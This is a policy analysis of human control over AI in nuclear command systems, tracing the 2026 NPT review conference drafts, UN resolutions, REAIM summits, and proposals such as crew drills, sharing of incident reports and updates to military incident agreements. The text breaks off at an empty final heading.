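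Human control over nuclear weapons requires time above all. Experts at a forum before the December 2026 conference on the nuclear ban treaty warned that AI could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis (Karim 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). A direct remedy would be to take weapons off high alert, as India has proposed since 1998 in its annual UN resolution on reducing nuclear danger. If crews needed hours to ready a missile, officers could check a suspicious alarm properly, whatever software had produced it. The United States and Russia have resisted this because they want the option of launching before their silos are hit, though keeping that option probably weakens human control more than any AI model now in use.

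### Why others cannot inspect the software

Arms inspectors can count missiles because missiles are hard to hide and slow to build. Software is easier to hide, and a warning program's owner could replace it hours after an inspector tested it. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the whole program, could show that the tested copy matched the one in use. But the inspector would have to trust the computer that reported the fingerprint, because it would be in a bunker that foreigners may not enter.

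Even full access to an AI model would not solve the problem. A modern model consists of billions of numbers that developers adjusted during training, and reading them does not reveal how the model will treat an unfamiliar event, so testers have to try examples. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To establish a rate below one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 tests without an error, and would have to start again after any update that changed the model's behaviour. The result would hold only if the simulated attacks in those tests resembled a real one.

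Governments have strong reasons to refuse even a limited inspection. Training data would reveal what their satellites and radars can detect, and an enemy with a copy of the model could search for inputs that fool it. Private suppliers may also withhold details of how they trained a model, even from their own governments. Geiss said that companies' design choices determine whether military AI is reliable, and UNIDIR is writing voluntary guidelines for the industry.

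These obstacles apply to foreign inspectors much more than to a government's own. A defence ministry can give an independent testing office full access without revealing anything to a rival.

### What governments could do

Research institutes, including SIPRI in October 2025, have proposed practical measures that fall well short of inspection: published doctrine, testing standards and exchanges about failures. A year later, SIPRI (2026) and Sweden returned to the subject at a panel in New York, where speakers discussed whether AI requires new measures to reduce nuclear risk or only changes to existing ones.

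A published doctrine would help most if it resolved the questions that the three formulas leave open. A government could state whether it lets AI sort warning data, draft options or plan strikes, and what happens if its leaders lose contact with their forces. It could promise never to count AI output as one of the two independent sources of warning that officers want before they call an attack real. Publishing these details would not reveal how to fool a sensor. The doctrine could still be false, but officers could object more easily if they saw their government break a precise rule than if they had only a slogan about human control.

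Testing standards should cover the people as well as the software. In a drill, instructors could feed a false alarm into the system without warning and count how many crews rejected it in the time available, which would reveal crews that approve everything. They could then feed in a realistic attack and count how many crews accepted it, to find those that ignore the computer. These two numbers would come closer to defining human control than anything states have agreed on, and would partly answer Russia's complaint that the term is undefined. Governments could agree on the method and keep their results secret.

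Sharing information about failures would have been useful long before AI. On 9 November 1979 the American warning centre's screens showed a massive Soviet attack, because somebody had run an exercise scenario on a computer connected to the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. The Air Force then built a separate site for testing software. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev learned of the incident from the press and wrote to President Carter in alarm, but received a dismissive answer. Washington would have lost little by privately explaining the fault and the repair, and Soviet officers could have checked whether their own centres had the same weakness.

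Companies that run nuclear power stations already report faults to one another in confidence, through an association that operators from East and West founded in 1989, after Chernobyl. They had a common interest, because an accident anywhere damages the whole industry. Nuclear-armed states have a similar interest in one another's false alarms, though they also gain from a rival's weaknesses in wartime and would hold back the most revealing cases. Washington and Moscow could begin by sharing reports of incidents more than twenty years old through their existing risk reduction centres.

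### The wider talks on military AI

Most diplomacy on military AI concerns conventional war, and nuclear command comes up only in passing. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on "responsible AI in the military domain" (REAIM) in 2023 and later raised the subject at the UN General Assembly.

| Date | Step | Support | Did not endorse, or voted against |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM summit, The Hague | About 60 states, including China and the United States | Russia, which the hosts had not invited |
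| November 2023 | US-led political declaration | Nearly 60 states by late 2024 | China, Russia |
| September 2024 | REAIM summit, Seoul | About 60 states | China |
| Autumn 2024 | Draft of resolution 79/239, First Committee | 165 votes | North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025 | Resolution 80/58, General Assembly | 167 votes | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| February 2026 | REAIM summit, A Coruña | 35 states | China, United States |

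In the political declaration, states promise to test military AI throughout its life, train its users to resist automation bias and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These measures would be useful in a warning centre. The first version, published by the United States in February 2023, also contained the Western formula on nuclear decisions, but the final version in November left it out. The formula returned at the Seoul summit in 2024, and about 60 governments have endorsed it, most of them without nuclear weapons.

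That support has since shrunk. At A Coruña, only 35 of the more than 80 countries present accepted a non-binding set of principles, according to Gamereactor's *USA og Kina nekter å undertegne internasjonal erklæring om militær kunstig intelligens*. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Ukraine were among the 35. Officials described a dilemma, because a government that restrains itself may fall behind rivals that do not. This fear is less reasonable for nuclear command than for drones, since a country gains nothing from a rival's false alarm and has little to lose by guarding against false alarms of its own.

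The General Assembly has kept the broader subject of military AI on its agenda, with large majorities. In resolution 79/239 it asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect states' views on military AI, with a focus on uses other than autonomous weapons, as the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records. Six states abstained on the draft in committee. In his June 2025 report, Guterres recommended a dedicated process open to all states. Resolution 80/58, on which five states abstained, provided for a smaller step, three days of informal exchanges in Geneva.

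The Netherlands told the First Committee in November 2025 that it wanted to move step by step, without presuming a fixed endpoint (United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025)). Russia called the text an attempt to promote "an exclusively Western approach" and said an existing UN commission could host the same conversation at no extra cost. The UN secretariat put the cost of the Geneva meeting at about $77,600. Russia also said that AI in weapons can reduce errors and miscalculation, and that exaggerating its risks is unacceptable. AI may reduce errors in a well-tested system, but that is a reason to share test methods rather than avoid the conversation. Iran, which abstained, worried that a few countries would monopolise the technology.

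The exchange took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 without the United States. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that delegates spent most of it on conventional operations, including the Maven system that helped American forces pick targets in Iran earlier in the year. Some participants warned of escalation if states integrate AI into nuclear command, and many repeated the narrow and already uncontroversial formula that humans must make any decision on nuclear use. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions to kill. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, and the participants largely agreed only that they should talk further.

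In the First Committee that October, the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement insisted on human control, while the United States said the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence" (PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*). Pakistan pointed out that armed forces already use AI to identify targets. Mennesson and Harjani had expected resolution 80/23 to give states a forum to discuss the human role in nuclear command. However, news reports of the session mention no vote on a follow-up to it or to resolution 80/58. The next REAIM summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027.

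American policy is not entirely consistent. The United States rejects UN debates on military AI, yet Geiss said that all five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States, had funded a new UNIDIR centre on AI, peace and security, which opened in mid-2026. A research institute cannot set rules or hold votes, which is probably why all five could accept the centre. It would be well suited to host work on how to test officers and warning software together.

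### Why the talks on autonomous weapons leave the nuclear question open

The separate talks on lethal autonomous weapons have gone further. In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee called for negotiations on an instrument. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on 21 November gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop one and recommend whether it should be binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains that campaigners had wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

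Whatever the experts produce will cover little of nuclear command. The convention deals with conventional weapons, so it would not apply even to Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed torpedo designed to cross an ocean without a crew. The definition of an autonomous weapon also limits what the rules would cover. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes such a weapon as one that selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. Software that labels a heat source as a missile, or ranks a president's options, does not attack, so even strict rules on autonomous weapons would not cover it.

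A strong instrument could still block one route to nuclear use. An autonomous drone that hunts missile launchers may be unable to tell conventional ones from nuclear ones, and its operator may not know in advance which launcher it will hit. If the experts recommend that a person approve each target, that person would at least have a chance to ask what the launcher carries.

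## Does progress need the consent of the nuclear-armed states?

Only the governments that own nuclear command systems can decide how much AI goes into them, so a rule they reject may change nothing. But any one of them can block a rule in a forum that works by consensus. In December 2025, supporters of human control over nuclear weapons won a majority vote in the General Assembly for resolution 80/23, which none of the nine nuclear-armed states supported. They then sought consensus at the NPT review conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026.

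Consensus at NPT review conferences is customary more than legally required. The rules of procedure allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance when the parties cannot agree, but they have never adopted a final document that way. In practice, each of the 191 parties has a veto, as MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* points out. An outvoted nuclear-weapon state would probably disown the document, which would then amount to little more than another UN General Assembly resolution.

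### Five drafts in sixteen days

The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a "zero draft" of the final document on 6 May, then revised it four times. The table shows how the wording on technology changed. The first three rows are based on *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, an unofficial comparison of the texts that matches the passages quoted elsewhere. The last two are based on Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, and the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

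| Draft | Human control | AI and other new technologies | Entanglement, and interference with command systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 6 May | "Over nuclear weapons at all times" | Measures to reduce the risks | Both named as risks |
| First revision, 13 May | Control "and involvement", but only over "decisions to employ nuclear weapons" | The same, with AI named | Both named as risks |
| Second revision, 17 May | "Full and effective" control over the same decisions | The same, plus the benefits for disarmament | Gone |
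| Third revision, 21 May | Gone | "Discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" | Gone |
| Final draft, 22 May | Gone | The same phrase | Gone |

Viet's first revision did not save the text, even though it brought the wording closer to what the nuclear-weapon states had already said. It took the word "involvement" from the Western commitment of 2022, narrowed the subject to decisions on use, and welcomed the five governments' own statements.

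The language on entanglement was removed earlier and attracted less attention, but its loss may have mattered more. Most nuclear-armed states had already promised some form of human control, but they had made no comparable promise to separate their nuclear and conventional forces. The zero draft would have committed all parties to work towards measures to address this entanglement.

The third revision also dropped other useful wording. The second revision had called for the nuclear-weapon states to agree on steps such as keeping their forces at the lowest feasible level of alert and giving leaders more time to decide. Elbahtimy found that the third called only for the five states to "explore voluntary measures", and added a clause saying that no single set of measures suits everyone.

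Published accounts disagree about how much of the language stayed in the final draft. InDepthNews reported that Viet had dropped the language on AI in nuclear command "entirely". The draft no longer mentioned human control or named AI, but according to the United Nations it kept the general phrase about emerging technologies. That phrase would have committed governments to very little, since they could hold the discussions without reducing any risk.

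### Who wanted the words removed

Many delegations supported the zero draft's paragraph on human control. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those that backed some version of it. Cambodia said that nobody may delegate a decision to use nuclear weapons to an automated system. Some delegations thought the paragraph too weak and said it did not deal adequately with AI in command systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). Russia objected that the reference was unnecessary.

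Russia's objection was surprising because its own report to the conference, submitted that spring, said that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. *Messages from Moscow*, in the newsletter strategicsimplicity (2026), interpreted this as Russia's first public statement of the kind and expressed hope that Russia would now accept similar language in the final document. The first revision welcomed such statements. Russia apparently objected to the conference asking for this policy, although it was willing to describe the policy itself.

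InDepthNews reports that Russia was the only objector, but this is harder to establish. Sethi and Samudra name no other objector, but they blame the nuclear-armed states collectively and suspect them of keeping human control as a bargaining chip. On 18 May delegates began going through the second revision in a meeting open to observers. The next day some states had the meeting closed, so the public account in Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026) ends at paragraph 14. The reference to human control, in paragraph 59, was gone two days later, and outsiders cannot tell who else, if anyone, spoke against it.

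*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to strip specific commitments from the draft, which is some evidence of wider resistance. But France, the United Kingdom and the United States had accepted broader wording on human control in 2022, and France and the United States had just reaffirmed it, so the three had little reason to oppose this paragraph, though they may not have defended it either. The idea that the paragraph was a bargaining chip is speculation, since no government is known to have offered or asked for anything in exchange.

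Supporters of the nuclear test ban did better in the same negotiation than supporters of human control. The United States tried to remove language in favour of the test-ban treaty, but a large majority kept it in, and the United States later said it had been ready to accept the final draft with that language. A majority can therefore win under a consensus rule if the objector does not care enough about the issue to block agreement. However, most states had ratified the test-ban treaty and earlier review conferences had backed it, whereas human control was a new subject. Supporters of human control never found out whether Russia would also have given way.

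### How even the weak text was lost

The conference failed for other reasons, chiefly a dispute over Iran. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran in February, after attacking its nuclear facilities the year before. The United States insisted that the document criticise Iran's failure to meet its inspection obligations. Iran refused, and complained that Viet had deleted a sentence about the attacks. By the last day, only the paragraph saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons" was still in brackets, which usually mark text that has not been agreed.

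Viet could have put the draft to the conference and forced any objector to speak up. He chose not to because he had seen that there was no consensus, and he told reporters that "no one blocked consensus". The American delegate blamed Iran, and Russia regretted that Viet had not tabled the text. The United States and Russia would apparently both have accepted the rest of the document, so the phrase on emerging technologies might well have passed if governments had settled the paragraph on Iran. However, Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that other disputes could also have prevented agreement on the draft, and that by the end many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much about it.

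A more useful provision also failed. Under the third revision, each of the five nuclear-weapon states would have had a session on its national report, with questions that other parties had submitted in advance. A delegation could have asked Russia what "decisive" human judgement means, or the United States which parts of its warning system use AI. The final draft kept only a weaker version, limited to one review cycle and to a "private plenary". The United States proposed adopting the section on the review process separately, and Japan supported this, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

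Something similar had happened in August 2022, when Russia alone blocked the draft document over wording on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which its forces had seized. That draft would have had states "better understand and minimize vulnerabilities" linked to disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities, and refrain from related actions "that could increase nuclear risks". *The Nuclear Order and Emerging Technologies* points out that the text did not explain how they should do this. But it mentioned cyber operations and called for restraint, while the final draft of 2026 called only for discussions.

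Neither conference failed because of its wording on technology. An NPT document covers subjects from disarmament to cancer treatment, and parties accept or reject it as a whole, so a sentence on AI can have every nuclear-weapon state's consent and still be lost because of a dispute about a power station. A forum with a narrower subject would avoid this problem, even if it also worked by consensus.

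### What each method has produced

The table sets the main results of consensus beside those of majority votes.

| Subject | Method | Result | Response of nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Consensus | An expert report in 2024, but none from the working group of 2022–23 | Experts from China, Russia and the United States accepted the 2024 report |
| Space | Vote | Call in 2022 to stop destructive missile tests | France, the United Kingdom and the United States in favour; China and Russia against; India abstained |
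| Cyber | Consensus | Eleven norms, a contact directory and a permanent forum | All nine accepted the norms |
| Cyber | Vote | Two rival groups, created in 2018 | Russia and the United States each opposed the other's group |
| AI in nuclear command | Consensus | Nothing adopted | Russia objected to the NPT wording |
| AI in nuclear command | Vote | Resolution 80/23 | None in favour, six against, three abstained |

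Consensus has worked best on cyber operations, where Russia and the United States both wanted some rules. But the norms they accepted do not mention nuclear command systems. The UN General Assembly was able to name those systems in resolution 80/23 because it did not need either government's approval.

A vote can also lead to consensus. The two rival cyber groups, for example, were created by vote, and both later agreed on reports by consensus. The choice between voting and consensus is therefore less stark than supporters of either tend to suggest, at least when states are deciding where to talk rather than what to give up.

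### The argument for waiting for consent

A government is more likely to carry out a request it has accepted, and the national reports of 2026 support this. The 2010 review conference, the last to reach consensus, called on all parties to report on how they implement the treaty. Russia made its statement on human judgement in one of these reports, and the United States and France used theirs to reaffirm human control. A request that all five nuclear-weapon states had accepted in 2010 thus led to some of the public statements that resolution 80/23 had sought a few months earlier. Consent did not guarantee a report, however, as China had not submitted one when strategicsimplicity reviewed them shortly before the 2026 conference.

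The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is a good precedent. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union each said it did not intend to station such weapons in space. The General Assembly unanimously welcomed these declarations that October and called on all states to refrain as well. Just over three years later the two governments signed the Outer Space Treaty, which made the promise binding. The Assembly helped by giving their understanding a wider audience, but did not have to overcome their opposition.

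This argument is weaker when the nuclear-armed states do not want to talk. Russia told the Assembly in 2025 that nuclear-armed states should take the lead on AI in command systems, then objected at the NPT conference to a paragraph calling for discussions on it. If progress needs these states' consent and they avoid the talks where they could give it, other states could wait indefinitely.

### The argument for voting first

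A vote makes governments take a public position. When the First Committee considered resolution 80/23, every delegation's vote went on record and several delegations explained their votes, so supporters know which objections they might resolve with better drafting. At the NPT conference, by contrast, Viet withheld the draft to spare everyone embarrassment, and the public learned second-hand why Russia opposed human control.

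Majority texts have sometimes won over governments that at first withheld support. In 1959 the UN General Assembly approved an Irish proposal to stop the spread of nuclear weapons by 68 votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining. In 1960 the United States abstained on a similar text. By 1961 both supported a third Irish resolution, which passed unanimously, and in 1968 they opened the NPT for signature. This case is encouraging for small states, but the parallel is imperfect because the superpowers accepted a rule that mainly restricted other countries, while a rule on nuclear command would restrict their own forces.

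The Arms Trade Treaty is a closer precedent, because it limits what powerful exporters may do. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in March 2013. Its supporters saved it days later by taking the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. China, India and Russia, all nuclear-armed, abstained. China joined in 2020, but India and Russia are still outside. The United States voted for the treaty but never ratified it.

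Other texts adopted by majority have had very little effect. In 1961 the General Assembly declared by 55 votes to 20 that using nuclear weapons violates the UN Charter. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and they still do not accept that every use would be illegal. At the 2026 conference an American delegate suggested that some uses might not have catastrophic humanitarian consequences. The majority also lost ground on the wording. Sethi and Samudra show that, over successive drafts, a warning about the consequences of "any use" became a warning about "nuclear war".

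The difference probably lies in how much a holdout must give up. China could join the Arms Trade Treaty and keep selling most of its weapons, but a government that accepted a ban on using nuclear weapons would have to abandon nuclear deterrence. A commitment to human control would require a relatively small concession, since it leaves deterrence intact and most nuclear-armed governments say they already practise it. A text on human control adopted by majority has a fair chance of winning over holdouts if it covers nothing else. Revealing how their warning software works would be a much larger concession, and probably none of them would accept it.

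### A text that states may join one by one

Governments can also avoid both methods by writing a declaration and inviting others to endorse it. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that the "Blueprint for Action" from the 2024 Seoul summit on military AI took this form. China stayed out, but France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States accepted its sentence on human control and involvement, according to the Arms Control Association. That is four more nuclear-armed states than voted for resolution 80/23, and the sentence used the broad Western formula.

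This method could also work inside the NPT. At the 2026 conference, 116 parties joined a statement on disarmament education without needing anyone else's consent. Supporters of human control could offer a similar statement at the next preparatory meeting, in Vienna in 2028, and include the words on entanglement that Viet removed. Russia could decline to sign the statement but could not delete its text. However, an endorsement is not binding, and a government may decline to renew it, as the United States did in 2026.

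### Would a government publish a policy because the Assembly asked?

Several nuclear-armed governments have stated their positions since the Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, but none of the statements can be clearly attributed to it. France, India and the United States largely repeated what they had said before the vote. Russia made its first such statement about five months after voting against the resolution. The resolution may have drawn Russia's attention to the subject, although the NPT's reporting rule was the immediate reason for the statement.

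Russia's response to an earlier resolution is better evidence. Russia opposed resolution 79/239 in committee, yet it answered the resolution's request for governments' views on military AI and called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint". This was a general position, not a detailed policy on nuclear command, but the majority did get an opponent of the resolution to put its views in writing.

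The Assembly had told the Secretary-General to collect those replies. The sponsors of resolution 80/23 could make the same request in a new text, asking him to write to all nine nuclear-armed states and publish their replies. A reply from India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan would be especially informative, because none of them reports to NPT conferences. So would a policy that ruled out systems able to start a decision on nuclear use by themselves, since the earlier pledges did not explicitly exclude them. If several governments sent such replies, other states would have good reason to keep voting without waiting for consent. If the only new statements by the next review conference in 2031 were in NPT reports, it would make more sense to focus on getting Russia to accept the paragraph on human control.

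## Should the three technologies be negotiated together?

States discuss satellites, computer networks and military AI in separate meetings at the United Nations, but in a crisis officers could face problems with all three at once. Wan, who directs research on weapons of mass destruction at SIPRI, a Swedish institute, argues that governments should study these dangers together. Wan does not call for a single treaty and leaves open whether a new forum covering all three is politically possible.

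### Why the combination matters

States have little experience of military operations that span these fields, and no shared understanding of which ones are provocative. A government might intend only a modest signal when it sends a spacecraft towards a satellite that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, but the satellite's owner might see a first step towards war. Wan adds that small cyber incidents that would not individually count as an attack can build up until a government treats them together as an attack.

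Wan also thinks diplomats focus too narrowly on AI inside NC3. During the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, mainstream media in both countries broadcast AI-generated stories of captured territory and successful strikes on strategic targets. A rule on human control of nuclear weapons would not have covered those stories, even though the people controlling the weapons could have believed them.

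Other specialists and officials agree. Project Ploughshares' *From Stockholm to Islamabad* calls for an approach that crosses fields. Ebo (2026), in *Opening Statement to the United Nations Disarmament Commission*, quoted the Secretary-General's finding that the ways technologies combine have received less attention than the technologies themselves. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General's disarmament advisers concluded in July 2026 that existing bodies may be poorly equipped for such risks. They all reason from plausible scenarios, because no known nuclear crisis has begun this way.

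### A crisis that crosses the boundaries

Suppose Russia and the United States are in a standoff over the Baltic. Russian hackers have broken into the ground station that receives data from American early-warning satellites, and the warning centre uses an AI model to interpret the data.

1. The hackers only want to be able to cut the link if war comes, but an error in their code delays and scrambles some of the data.
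2. The model has never met this fault. It reports that two satellites are failing at once and rates an attack on them as the likeliest cause.
3. Officers check the orbits and find that a Russian inspection spacecraft passed close to one of the satellites that morning. The visit was routine, but it seems to confirm the model's report.
4. Washington puts its bombers on alert. Officials in Moscow, who do not know about the faulty code, see preparations for a first strike and disperse their mobile missiles.

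The table shows where states could discuss each part.

| Part of the crisis | UN or NPT process | What states have agreed there |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked ground station | Global Mechanism | A norm against damaging critical infrastructure, which may not cover delayed data |
| Unannounced approach to a satellite | Working group on an arms race in space | No rule yet |
| The AI model's error | General Assembly and informal exchanges in Geneva | A call for human oversight, which the officers exercised |
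| Bombers on alert, missiles dispersed | NPT review conferences | Nothing in 2026 |
| Officers' belief that the fault and the visit were one attack | None | Nothing |

The space and cyber talks could also both overlook the ground station, since negotiators in each have paid little attention to nuclear warning. Specialists working alone might also miss the connection. For example, the model's developers could test it on noisy data without considering a hacker's mistake. Even if Russia had told American diplomats about the spacecraft's visit, the notice might not have reached the warning centre.

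But one effective rule in any of these fields might have been enough to prevent or limit the crisis. It would not have started if the hackers had stayed out, and it would probably have been milder if the officers had known about the spacecraft in advance. The scenario is therefore a good argument for analysing the technologies together, but a much weaker one for negotiating on them together.

### Mapping, chairs and scientists

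Wan mainly proposes that states work through such scenarios and tell one another which systems they value most and which acts would alarm them most. Allies would do this first, through wargames and joint exercises, and rivals would join when relations improve. This order is realistic, but the most dangerous misunderstandings are between rivals, and an exercise within NATO cannot show how Chinese officers would interpret an event. Governments may also hesitate to tell a rival what they fear, because the rival could use that knowledge to pressure them.

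The European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) suggests a method that would reveal less. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states would explain how it understands another's doctrine, and that other state would say where the explanation was wrong. The five could also describe in general terms what they would do at each stage of an invented crisis. Private experts could run exercises for them and report where the doctrines clash most dangerously.

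Wan also suggests that the Secretary-General regularly convene the chairs of the different UN processes and the UN offices for disarmament and for outer space. This would cost little, and the chairs could at least ensure that somebody covers the ground station. But they could not commit their members to anything, as Russia showed when it dismissed the chair's summary of the 2023 space talks.

A scientific body for the NPT is the most developed idea. *The Nuclear Order and Emerging Technologies* recommends a working group on science and technology within the treaty, and Wan proposes a subsidiary body of the review process. Both could be modelled on the TPNW's Scientific Advisory Group, which Mexico's *Review process of the mandate and terms of reference* (2025) describes as the first of its kind under a multilateral treaty on nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a scientific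 advisory board.

Such a group could explain to diplomats how a fault in a ground station might look to a warning officer. It could also examine the technologies' benefits, which might make nuclear-armed states more willing to accept it. Schiff and Ashtakala (2026), in *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*, complain that NPT debates dwell on AI in command systems and neglect its use in detecting secret nuclear programmes, and they want a technical dialogue on detection instead. However, scientists without access to secret command systems could only describe general risks. The NPT's parties would also have to agree to create the group, and four nuclear-armed states are outside the treaty.

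### What the older military agreements could add

Wan's most practical suggestion is to update existing agreements on how armed forces behave near each other. The first of these, the 1972 incidents-at-sea agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, was a response to years of harassment at sea. In May 1967, for example, the American destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days. The agreement requires warships to keep clear of each other and bars them from simulating attacks. Crews also use agreed signals to show what they are doing, and each side gives notice of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft. Officers from the two navies meet every year to review complaints. They kept doing so after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when Washington broke off many other contacts.

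The United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1989) contains the text of the later American-Soviet pact, which extended this approach to land and air. Besides barring interference with command networks, the pact covers straying into the other side's territory, dangerous use of lasers, and hampering the other side in an agreed "Special Caution Area". A crew that detects interference with its networks may radio the forces it suspects, using set frequencies and phrases. If those forces find they are the cause, they must stop quickly. A joint military commission meets at least once a year to review compliance.

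This procedure would suit the ground station well because it starts with a question instead of an accusation. The 1989 text would not apply for several reasons, but an update could address them.

| Limit in the 1989 agreement | Possible update |
|---|---|
| Applies only to forces near each other | Cover interference with warning networks from any distance |
| Excludes spacecraft from the equipment it protects | Include satellites, and require notice of close approaches |
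| Requires possible injury or damage | Count lost or delayed warning data as harm |
| Relies mainly on radio contact between local commanders | Add the nuclear risk reduction centres |
| Binds only Russia and the United States | Offer the same terms to China |

The change on spacecraft would be the easiest, since a close approach in orbit resembles one at sea and neither side wants a collision. The change on networks would be much harder, because intelligence agencies enter networks on purpose and want to stay in them. When the two governments concluded the pact, officials said it covered only unintentional acts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*.

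Governments have updated such agreements before. Wan reports that Norway and Russia revised their agreement on incidents at sea in 2021 to cover remotely operated deep-sea vehicles and a larger area, and that other states have added minimum distances and rules on lasers. Those changes were to rules about ships, though, and Norway and Russia made theirs before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Wan also suggests revisiting two voluntary codes in Asia, one for unplanned encounters between warships and one for military aircraft.

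### The case for separate talks

Space, cyber and AI each need different expertise. Someone who can calculate orbits may know little about tracing an intrusion or testing an AI model, and few countries could send all three specialists to one meeting. Small delegations benefit when the UN merges duplicate groups, as it did with its two groups on space, but those groups needed the same experts.

States also protect the mandates they have negotiated. The UN Disarmament Commission's *Chair's summary* (2025) records delegations insisting that a working group on emerging technologies should not duplicate other UN processes. One view was that it must also avoid issues assigned to the commission's other working group, on nuclear disarmament. Under that rule, the technology group could not discuss how technology affects nuclear weapons. India, by contrast, has objected to fragmented work on space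 threats.

The main danger of linking subjects is that a dispute over one can stop progress on all of them. This happened in April 2026 at the Disarmament Commission, where all UN members discuss disarmament but do not negotiate treaties. The commission was due to finish three years of work on nuclear disarmament and emerging technologies. The United States refused to have technology on the agenda, said the commission was the wrong forum and accused the UN of seeking "centralized governance", according to *UN Disarmament Commission Suspends Meeting over U.S. Objections* (Flatoff, 2026). The commission could not adopt an agenda, so the nuclear working group also lost its session, though it might have failed anyway.

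American and Soviet negotiators had a similar experience after they opened joint talks on medium-range missiles, long-range missiles and space weapons in 1985. At Reykjavik the next year, Mikhail Gorbachev would not accept a deal on missiles without limits on American missile defence in space, and the summit ended without agreement. In February 1987 he agreed to negotiate on medium-range missiles separately, and that December the two countries signed a treaty to eliminate them.

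Linkage does help bargaining in one way, by letting governments trade concessions across fields. Washington might accept limits on interceptors in orbit if Russia and China promised to stay out of its warning networks. Neither offer is likely to be attractive on its own. Such a trade would be easier among three governments than among all 193 UN members. Experience in the 1980s suggests that negotiators should keep open the option of signing one part first.

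The UN's advisers found that transparency measures tend to lose participants when they stand alone, but also weaken when the agreement they belong to collapses, as happened to the protection of monitoring satellites under New START. They considered mechanisms limited to one issue especially valuable in periods of deep mistrust.

### Attempts to link the processes

The General Assembly's committees on disarmament and on peaceful uses of space held a joint meeting in 2015, according to United Nations records, and met jointly again in 2022 and 2024. These meetings connected civilian and military work on space but did not include the cyber or nuclear talks. The two committees still discuss space under separate agenda items.

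A group of states without nuclear weapons went further at the NPT in April 2025. The Stockholm Initiative's *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament, arms control* (2025) set out the nuclear risks of AI, cyber operations and anti-satellite weapons in one paper. Its 14 sponsors, including Germany, Japan and Kazakhstan, asked the five nuclear-weapon states to develop a common framework to reduce these risks and to promise not to attack or interfere with one another's NC3. A reference to such interference was cut during drafting at the 2026 review conference.

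The five nuclear-weapon states could discuss all three technologies in the P5 process, which began in 2009. The Arms Control Association's *The Potential of the P5 Process* describes the process's aims as understanding one another's doctrines, reassuring other NPT members and preparing for disarmament talks. Some states without nuclear weapons called the process a "cartel", though most welcomed it.

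The Japan Times (2022) reported that in January 2022 Fu Cong, a senior Chinese official, proposed adding outer space, missile defence and AI to the agenda of the P5 process, the talks among the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and Western governments cut back their dealings with Moscow. By April 2026, when Britain was in the chair, the five were still describing the causes of nuclear risk and giving formal presentations on doctrine, according to the European Leadership Network. Britain had been cautious about adding subjects. Russia, and to a lesser extent China, resisted new measures but had become willing to talk about specific ones.

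The United States then proposed working groups, notice of missile launches and better crisis communication among all the P5 states. In May, the State Department said these ideas "have not yet gained consensus", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). A companion commentary in the European Leadership Network series complains that China has treated its part in the P5 process as an adequate substitute for direct security talks with Washington.

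The nuclear dialogue that Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin promised in November 2026 offers another opportunity. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests starting with a three-way agreement to announce missile launches and with a Chinese centre like the nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow. China may refuse, because it has long argued that the two larger nuclear powers must reduce their arsenals first. But a round-the-clock centre would help with any of these technologies without separate negotiations on each. On 11 September 2001 the United States used its centre to assure Russia that the American alert was not aimed at it. In the Baltic scenario, officers could use the same link to ask about the spacecraft and the failing data together.

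### What would settle the question

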